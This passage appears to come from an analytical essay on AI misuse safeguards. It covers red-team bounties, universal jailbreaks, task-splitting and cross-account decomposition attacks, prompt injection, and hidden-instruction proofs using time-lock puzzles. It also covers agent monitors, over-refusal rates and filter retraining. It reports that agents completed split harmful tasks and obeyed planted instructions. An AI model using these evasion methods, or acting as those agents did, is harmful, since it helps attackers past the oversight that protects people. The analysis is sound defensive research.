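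In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. For that portion, the system weights the probe's and classifier's scores about equally. Red teamers attacked this system and its predecessors, all of which guarded models from 2025. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

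| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The system clearly saves compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were exactly as easy to break per query as the separate classifiers, it would still do this well by chance about 15% of the time. The gain is also uncertain because the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

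In the table, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both figures include correct refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is even lower. Comparing these two rates is fairer than comparing 0.050% with the 0.38 points of 2025, which was an increase over an unguarded model, measured on far fewer conversations.

### Attacks that got through

Defenders did much worse in other studies. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them with high success rates, by adapting their attacks to each one. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models via Intent Manipulation* (2025), Zhuang, Jin and colleagues tested 2024 models such as GPT-4o and found that guardrails that analyse a request's intent also fail often. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government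 body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because the tests differed in who attacked, what help they had and what counted as success.

### A checklist for red-team results

1. Who attacked?
2. How long did they spend?
3. What did they learn from each failed attempt?
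4. Did one method have to work on every question?
5. Were the answers useful to an attacker?
6. How many attempts did the safeguards flag?
7. How many harmless requests did the safeguards refuse?

Different attackers can reverse a red-team result, so a bounty that nobody wins is evidence only about the people who entered. In the bounty for the system with two exchange classifiers, one small and one larger, nobody found a single method that got the system to answer every question in full detail. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

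Total hours can also mislead because they are spread across many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the first bounty took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active participant, and the average in the public demo was about 11. The bounty's total equals about two years of full-time work, but neither test shows what one expert could do in that time. The time taken to find a break is more informative. It was 30 hours for the one high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' final system and 100 hours for a universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier.

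Red teaming increasingly relies on computing power instead of human hours. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI did much of its internal testing with access to Astra's written reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. The testing found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

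Four outside companies could see which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked a request, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Ordinary users get much less information. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards work when the testers have this extra help. For the same reason, a successful attack by these testers is weaker evidence that someone without the help could do the same.

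Requiring a universal jailbreak can hide worrying partial failures, a criticism that software developer Simon Willison made of Anthropic's first bounty. Sharma and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a beginner needs reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which matches the bounty's best participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an expert who is stuck on only one step still has a 60% chance, so the argument mainly applies to beginners.

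An answer can also pass a grader without being very useful. In the best bounty reports, participants often asked a more innocent version of the question or obtained very long answers that happened to cover enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants mostly beat the grading rather than the classifiers. That may be too generous to the classifiers. If an innocent version of a question produces half the expected detail, either the grader rewarded harmless knowledge or the classifiers let harmful knowledge through, and the score doesn't show which.

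How useful a jailbreak is depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check it by giving other models the same tasks. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale that gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, however many tasks it works on.

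Flags matter because a failed attempt can expose the attacker. In the calculation about retrying rewritten attacks, failures had no consequences. That is true in a bounty, but a company can suspend a customer's account. Red teamers sent about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability in the separate classifiers, and 198,000 for the one in the final system. If the classifiers flagged even a tenth of those queries, there would have been thousands of warnings before each success.

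A safeguard can always look more robust by refusing more requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with requests it thought a model should refuse and others it considered harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that stops the reported technique over 99% of the time but also causes more false alarms in routine coding.

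### Do the breaks refute the hope?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. OpenAI thinks that some probably exist for any model of this kind. A classifier that attackers can never get past is therefore not a realistic hope.

But a claim of stability under attack is about how much effort evasion takes, and for some systems that effort has risen sharply. The institute tested how hard it was to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one. The other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team needed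 about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding jailbreaks. FAR.AI ran automated combinations of known techniques against four models and called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

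The rise in the cost of attacks is real progress, and the evidence supports that conclusion better than one of plain failure. But it protects less than the figures suggest, because attackers pay most of the cost only once. Until the company patches a universal jailbreak, its finder can reuse it and share it with others. If 1,000 people use a method that took seven hours to find, that is about 25 seconds of expert work per person. Attackers can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough for their purpose, so Grok's $58 may matter more than the $14,000.

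Flagged attempts give defenders a chance to act before an attack succeeds. In one session that The Star describes, the institute's algorithm sent thousands of automated prompts before it got past the model's safeguards. A company that notices such a stream can stop it, even if its classifier would eventually have failed. That is a success for the whole system of safeguards, and it depends on someone acting on the flags.

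The gains are also uneven. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests that misuse may be easier to block where the information has few harmless uses. In those areas, the content of a question is a good guide to the asker's intent, so a content classifier can partly replace an intent detector. This substitution works much less well for security testing, where attackers and defenders make the same requests, and hardly at all for requests to write a convincing invoice.

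## Finding what the text cannot reveal about intent

An honest supplier and a thief can send identical emails about new bank details, and they can type identical requests to have a chatbot write those emails. A classifier that has only the request must treat the two senders alike. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

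The same argument limits how well a detector can do over many requests. Suppose that a share q of malicious requests follows exactly the same distribution as benign ones, so that any given text is as common in that share as it is among benign requests. The detector then flags that share at its false-positive rate. At best, it flags every other malicious request, so

detection rate ≤ (1 − q) + q × false-positive rate.

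Flipping a coin on doubtful requests doesn't help, because the detector has to flip the same coin for both groups.

With q = 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the ceiling is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 40.6%. Among 10,000 requests of which 10 are malicious, the best possible result is roughly this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

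Only about one flag in 26 is correct. To catch nine of the ten malicious requests, the detector would have to flag at least 83% of the benign ones, which is more than 8,300 false alarms.

The 60% figure is invented. The real share is hard to measure, because researchers would have to find out how people used the answers to ordinary-looking requests. Attackers can raise the share by copying honest users, but that limits them to requests honest users would make.

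The bound depends on the whole distribution, not just on a few shared texts. Suppose the six malicious requests all concern one narrow topic, which also accounts for ten of the benign requests. A detector that flags the whole topic catches all six, and its false-positive rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. But it refuses every honest person who asks about that topic, so a low overall false-positive rate can hide a very high one in a particular field.

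### Requests written to look ordinary

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, built a filter that uses an LLM to rate the motive behind a request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and blocks anything below 2. They tried eight known jailbreaks on 11 models, using a copy of each model as its own filter. One jailbreak that disguises requests as computer code got harmful answers 61% of the time without the filter, but only 2% of its requests passed the filter. Requests rephrased as questions about the past passed 75% of the time.

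This suggested that ordinary-looking requests are harder to filter, so Xu and colleagues had another LLM surround each harmful request with realistic detail. In the more successful of two versions, 96% of the requests passed the filter. Without the filter, the models gave harmful answers to 95% of them. The automated judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse as harmful, so the 95% figure may overstate what an attacker would gain.

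Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4o analyse samples of the new attack and write instructions for a filter against it. The filter let through only about 4% to 28% of the attacks, depending on the model and the set of requests. The researchers did not measure how many honest requests it blocked.

That missing number matters because of the bound. If the attack requests had followed the same distribution as honest ones, a filter that blocked 72% to 96% of them would have blocked honest requests at the same rate. So either the filter is useless in practice, or the attack requests had a style that distinguished them from honest ones. The second seems likelier, since GPT-4o wrote the instructions from samples of the attack. An attacker who learned about the filter could try another style.

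The study also included a survey, which asked 95 people whether a chatbot should answer seven requests that could come from an honest user or a malicious one:

| Request | Refuse | Unsure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Common scams | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| Common gaslighting tactics | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| How a burglar carried out a crime | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
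| How hackers broke into a website | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school lab | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Which pornographic sites to block for a child | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

Most of the requests came with an innocent reason, such as checking whether the user's parents had fallen for a scam. Such reasons are weak evidence of intent because an attacker can easily make one up, like the pretext in a phishing email. The respondents don't seem to have relied much on these reasons. A worried parent's request got the least support, which suggests that respondents were thinking about what the answer would contain.

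### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

Attackers don't have to ask for the harmful thing at all if they can assemble it from answers to harmless questions. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the attacker learns instead of whether any single answer breaks a rule. For a harmful question with one correct answer, let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in that answer beforehand and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

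p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, an attacker who goes from 25% to 90% confidence gains 0.9 × log(3.6), or 1.15. Multiplying by p₁, the final confidence, gives little weight to gains that leave confidence low. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% and going from 10% to 90% both multiply confidence by nine, but the leakage is 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second.

Suppose a safeguard guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues prove that for k questions chosen in advance,

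total expected leakage ≤ kε + a term for dependence between the answers.

The last term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. Even then, a limit of 0.05 per answer only guarantees that 20 answers leak no more than 1, which is close to the 1.15 in the example. To guarantee that 20 answers leak no more than 0.1, the defender must limit each to 0.005.

Such a limit makes the system less useful to honest users. The safeguard that Glukhov and colleagues analyse returns the real answer with probability equal to the limit ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak, and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst answer leaks 0.5, a limit of 0.005 means that honest and malicious users alike get an answer 1% of the time. This safeguard is crude, but they also prove an upper bound on what an honest user can learn under any safeguard with the same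 guarantee. Honest users lose most when what they want to know overlaps with the harmful knowledge.

In one set of experiments, small LLMs tried to extract answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from a larger LLM with filters on its inputs and outputs. Splitting the questions into parts leaked more than a standard automated jailbreak did. On biology questions, for example, one attacking model's mean leakage was 0.95 with splitting and 0.43 with jailbreaking, and splitting triggered the filters less often. The advantage was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons.

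Splitting a harmful task into parts is more dangerous when the target is an agent, because the agent can carry out each part. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories and messaging systems. They had GPT-4o split each task into about six parts on average, then gave the parts to an agent one at a time, clearing its memory in between. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, the same six refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. These agents fully completed between 43% and 68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes, not refusals.

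Three misuse classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts benign and flagged the rest. If the flags were independent, a six-part task would still trigger at least one about 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶). But a defender can infer little from one flag on a routine-looking step unless something connects that step to the other five.

Kothamasu and colleagues show that splitting removes most of the cues that agents and misuse classifiers rely on. They didn't test whether honest users send similar requests, so their results don't give a value for q. They also cite a real espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for the company's coding agent.

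### What a fast filter cannot compute

Even when a text does reveal an attacker's purpose, a filter may not have time to find it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this using time-lock puzzles, which take moments to create but a long time to solve. A well-known kind asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't speed that up. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut.

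In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that solving a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
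- The filter is significantly faster than the model it guards. (Ball and colleagues argue that a developer with an equally powerful, trusted filter could use it in place of the model.)
- Innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message.
- The model decodes such messages and obeys them.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues prove that no fast filter can make certain models safe, and they construct one such model for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief exploited one to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

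They also prove that even a slow filter fails if the model shares a secret key with the attacker and the filter can't break standard cryptography. Filters on the model's answers can fail too, even if they run for longer than the model. In that proof, an answer looks ordinary but carries a hidden harmful message, and neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard that defines harm.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no filter outside a model works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. An external filter may do well against an ordinary chatbot that doesn't decode hidden messages. The theorems also don't cover safeguards that use the model's internal activations, as the latest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers does.

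### Judging the answer instead of the asker

If a detector can't tell who is asking, a developer can try to make the answer safe for anyone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5. Its earlier model, o3, had learned to comply or refuse depending on the intent a prompt implied. The model gave full specifications when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The difference in wording was not reliable evidence about the person asking, and an attacker could easily choose the neutral version.

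Safe-completion training rewards the model for each answer by

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A complete set of dangerous instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, which earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications and pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals.

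Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, its unsafe answers were also less harmful, with 14.7% rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful 56% of the time and o3 more helpful 32% of the time.

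GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so we can't attribute all of this to the training method. In a fairer comparison, between two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, safe-completions made answers safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On the biological prompts, safety was about the same, but safe answers were more helpful by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. The method's clearest benefit is that the model refuses honest people less often without becoming more dangerous.

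Users prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people the same chatbot questions and asked them to imagine either a harmless or a malicious motive. General answers without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the motive made almost no difference. This result reflects satisfaction, not safety, since participants playing malicious users also liked full compliance best. The partial answers were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything had been left out, so an honest user might not realise that a better answer existed.

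OpenAI's policy focuses on the answer, but it still requires the model to refuse when a user openly states a plan to cause harm, even if the information is generally harmless. This helps against the share 1 − q of attackers who reveal their intent. For everyone else, the policy sets one level of detail, so a licensed fireworks technician gets the same answer as an arsonist who hides his intent.

The approach also helps little when the harm isn't in the answer itself. An email about new bank details is the same useful text whether an honest supplier or a thief sends it. Splitting a task across several requests causes the same problem, because each answer can be safe even if the combination isn't.

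### Judging what an agent does

With agents, a monitor can check actions as well as text. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on about 6,200 records of agents at work. Some agents had users who split harmful tasks into parts. Others met a prompt injection, a malicious instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitors gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10 as each record unfolded. These are results for four of the 17 monitor configurations, all using the same open model:

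| What the monitor rates | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injections | First flag at the right time, split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of all the tasks so far | 0.960 | 0.521 | 17% |
| Agent's current action, given the full history | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43% |
| Agent's current action alone | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33% |
| Suspicious passages that another step extracts from the history | 0.953 | 0.990 | 50% |

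On injections, the monitor that rated intent did barely better than chance, because the malicious text appears in both the harmful and the benign records. In the harmful records the agent obeys the planted instruction, while in the benign ones it reads the same kind of instruction and ignores it. Monitors that rated the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99.

Timing was much worse on split tasks than on injections. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the attacker's goal. Monitors that judged actions did this on only 33% to 50% of harmful split tasks, mostly because they flagged too early. On injections, where the window is usually just two messages long, the two best monitors' first flags were well timed in at least 90% of cases.

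Counting every early flag as a failure is harsh. In a sample of 21 early flags, 20 came after something harmful had already appeared in the conversation, and a defender who mainly wants to stop the attack may be happy to stop it early. But the monitors also had trouble recognising good behaviour. With most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

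These results come from monitors that were allowed to flag up to 10% of benign records. Under that limit, the monitor in the second row caught 94% of harmful split tasks. Among 10,000 tasks, 10 of them malicious, it would catch about nine and raise around 1,000 false alarms. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and no attacker in the main tests adapted to the monitors. The benchmark therefore supports judging actions over content, but it doesn't establish that either approach holds up under attack.

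### When the history is incomplete

A monitor can reassemble a split task only if it knows that the parts belong together. An attacker can send each part from a different account and combine the answers elsewhere. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an ideal defender could do against this attack. The defender has every request ever sent and knows which piece of functionality each one would provide, but not who will combine the answers.

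For each harmful task, the defender's cheapest option is to find the part that the fewest honest users also ask for, and block everyone who asks for it. Let D be the number of honest requests this would block across all tasks, and B the number that the defender is willing to block. If the honest requests look the same as the attacker's and the attacker gets one try, the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee across all the tasks is

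1 − B / D,

or zero if B is larger than D.

Sun and colleagues' data contain 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same functionality. If a defender will block only 1% of the honest requests, or 114, the attacker still succeeds 94% of the time. Stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of the honest requests (D = 1,998). The indistinguishability bound applies here too, but in this case even a complete record of the text doesn't help the defender.

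Retries give the attacker a further advantage, as they do with rewritten attacks. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

Defenders do better when accounts help distinguish attackers from honest users. If honest users keep returning under accounts that the service recognises, while attackers need new ones, a rule that blocks certain requests from new accounts can stop an attacker who has only one try, with little effect on honest users. The advantage disappears if honest users also arrive under new accounts, or if attackers can retry freely. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend evidence or constraints from outside the text,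 such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. If a new account cost $50, an attacker who split a task into six parts and used a separate account for each would pay $300 per attempt, while an honest newcomer would pay $50 once.

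## Keeping the detector accurate after attackers respond

If attackers can eventually get past any detector, its owners need to repair it quickly. They have to notice that it is failing, label some of the new attacks and retrain it, while attackers look for the next way around it.

### Noticing failure before the labels arrive

A rising error rate can show that a detector is losing accuracy, but measuring it requires true labels, which often arrive late. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, report that antivirus vendors may take weeks to agree on how to label a newly discovered variant. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) therefore describes error-rate alarms as being of limited use for malware. The alternative is to monitor the incoming data for changes, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining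 of Malware Classification Models* (2026) does.

Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, applies this idea to single items and sets aside those that the detector shouldn't judge. It uses a method called conformal evaluation. Suppose the detector calls a new app benign. Transcend gives the app a nonconformity score, which measures how unlike known benign apps it is, and calculates

p = (known benign apps with a score at least as high) / (all known benign apps).

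If 30 of 1,000 known benign apps are at least as unusual as the app being tested, p is 0.03. If the threshold for benign verdicts is 0.05, p falls below it, so the system would withhold the verdict and send the app to an analyst. Malicious verdicts have their own threshold.

The original version was impractical because it retrained the detector once for every app in the training data. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their revision holds out a tenth of the apps at a time and takes about 36 hours. They also found that the original test had been too easy, because it joined two unrelated collections, which created a much sharper change than real drift does.

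A linear detector trained on Android apps from 2014 had an F1 of 0.48, averaged over time, when tested on apps from the next four years. When the best version of the new system set some apps aside, the detector's F1 on the rest was 0.95. Setting apps aside when the detector's own probability estimate was low helped much less, raising the score from 0.46 to 0.53.

In two of the three versions, the detector had an F1 score of zero on the apps that the system rejected, which means it would have missed all the malware among them. It may still have classified the benign apps correctly, so the score doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that every rejected app would have been misclassified.

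The 0.95 also doesn't account for the work of judging the rejected apps. The test data contained only about 140 apps a day, and about 26 of them were rejected, which seems manageable for a company that can label 80 a day. But Haque and colleagues put the real number of new malicious Android apps at over 300,000 a month, and rejecting 15% of those would leave 1,500 a day to judge.

A more basic limit is that these methods can miss a new attack that looks familiar, because they detect only unfamiliar items. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter for chatbot prompts that retrains when it meets unfamiliar ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on six new threats, and it didn't flag two of them as unfamiliar. Both were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. An email about new bank details from Tom's hijacked mailbox would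 probably look familiar too.

### Choosing what analysts label

The items a detector rejects because it can't judge them are often the most useful to label. *DRMD* (2025) points out that this rejection can substitute for active learning, in which the system picks a few new items for analysts to label and then retrains on them.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured what different labelling budgets buy. They trained detectors on one year of apps, then updated them every month and tested each update on the following month. A simple linear detector asked for labels on the apps it was least sure about. Their own method also compared each app with its nearest labelled neighbours and gave priority to apps whose neighbours contradicted the detector's verdict. The table gives the share of malware missed:

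| Labels a month | Linear, 2013–2018 | New method, 2013–2018 | Linear, 2020–2021 | New method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

False-positive rates stayed below 1% throughout. Without any updates, a detector missed 38% of the malware from the older period. With 50 labels a month, about 1% of the apps, even the simple method of choosing which apps to label cut the misses by more than half. The new method's advantage over the simple one was much larger on the newer apps, but raising it from 50 to 200 labels a month did not improve its results there.

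The choice of which samples to label affects how well a detector recovers after missing a malware family. In June 2014, both detectors missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up almost half of the malware they missed. The new method picked some Mecor samples for labelling, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The linear detector never picked any, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

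These error rates are somewhat optimistic. Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts with labels based on antivirus verdicts collected later, so each label was available immediately and treated as correct. Real analysts would have had to judge new families before antivirus vendors agreed on them.

Newer tests are also harder. Haque and colleagues report that the 2023 method had an F1 of 92.4% on the seven-year collection but only 43% on LAMDA, the twelve-year benchmark. LAMDA has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, so the scarcity of malware in those years may explain part of the drop. Haque and colleagues' own system, CITADEL, reached 77.7%. It also learns from unlabelled apps, by randomly altering their features and training the detector to keep its high-confidence verdicts. Without new labels each month, CITADEL scored only 30.9%. *HYDRA* (2026) reports a smaller advance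 on another collection. With a budget of 100 labels, its method missed 37.6% of malware, while the 2023 method missed 38.9%.

Detectors that train on their own verdicts still need real labels. DroidEvolver, which Barbero and colleagues tested, trained this way and held steady for most of two years, then got rapidly worse as it trained on its own errors. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents another method of this kind, says that such training delays the effects of drift but that real labels may eventually become necessary.

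Asking for labels gives attackers a new way to manipulate the detector, though, by submitting apps designed to attract the analysts' attention and to shift the detector's boundary once it learns from them. Chen and colleagues warn that this can work even if the analysts label every app correctly, and that nobody has a good defence.

### Retraining on attacks already seen

Defenders can also create their own training examples by applying a known attack to old malware. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested how far this protects a detector against other attacks. Some of their attacks disguised text or function calls in an app's code, and others hid the permissions listed in its manifest, a file that tells Android what the app needs. The researchers retrained detectors on altered versions of 40 malicious apps and tested them on altered versions of 100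 others.

These are the detection rates for two detectors that use Drebin's features:

| Detector and test attack | Before retraining | Retrained on encrypted text | Retrained on hidden permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, encrypted text | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear, hidden permissions | 42% | 51% | 88% |
| Neural network, encrypted text | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network, hidden permissions | 58% | 51% | 77% |

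Retraining on hidden permissions roughly doubled the linear detector's detection rate against that attack, and the improvement carried over almost fully to a randomised version of the same attack. Retraining on encrypted text helped little against hidden permissions and made the neural network slightly worse.

Berger and colleagues conclude that retraining works best against attacks on the same part of the app. Their results only partly fit this rule, because training on hidden permissions helped against encrypted text about as much as training on encrypted text did. They note that both detectors rely heavily on permissions. Training with permissions hidden may have made the detectors use a wider range of features.

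The training attacks also had to be realistic. Against the call-based detector MaMaDroid, two attacks that moved code around cut detection to 0%. Retraining on either attack raised detection to 79% against one and 96% against the other. Retraining on simulated attacks that directly edited the list of features left detection at 0%.

All of these attacks were chosen in advance, and nobody tried to get past the retrained detectors. The gains show that a defender can fix a known weakness, but they don't measure how long an attacker would need to find another.

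### Learning from one jailbreak

Language models have made this kind of retraining much faster, because they can turn one observed attack into many training examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested five defences, giving them one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.

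The best defence retrained a classifier that screens prompts. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants the researchers had held back. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them.

In another defence, a model wrote text patterns to match the jailbreaks. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effectiveness than the classifier did when tested on the variants.

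Peng and colleagues assume that somebody notices each jailbreak after it succeeds. They caution that a patch may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Someone who used a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon would still have them after the patch. The patch would do more to hinder fraudsters who need a model's help every day.

The security company Sangfor has used a similar method since April 2026 to update the filter it sells for language models. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that the method handled 14 of 15 new threats in about two months. The exception was an attack in a language for which the system couldn't write good training examples. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Staff still confirm every threat before the system trains on it, partly to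 stop attackers from feeding it misleading examples.

Updating the filter for one threat again did little to protect against others. After five updates for other threats, its F1 on harmful requests disguised as mathematics had risen only from 58% to 69%. The update for that disguise raised it to 97%.

### Repair time against search time

Whether 16 hours is fast enough depends on how long attackers need to find the next method. Suppose they need S hours, and defenders then need N hours to notice the attack and R hours to repair the detector. If attackers start searching again after each repair, the share of time during which they have a working method is

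(N + R) / (S + N + R).

Neither Peng nor Ming and their colleagues measured S. In the red-team results, an expert took about seven hours to break one system's safeguards, while a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours. These systems are different from Sangfor's, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic:

| Time to notice and repair | Open to attack if S = 7 hours | Open to attack if S = 100 hours |
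|---|---|---|
| 24 hours + 65 hours | 93% | 47% |
| 24 hours + 16 hours | 85% | 29% |
| 1 hour + 16 hours | 71% | 15% |

Fast repair helps little when attackers can easily find the next evasion. It helps much more when the detector is already hard to evade, so it can't replace features that attackers find hard to change. Noticing evasions sooner also helps. With S at 100 hours, cutting the time to notice from a day to an hour halves the exposure. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone spotted the threat.

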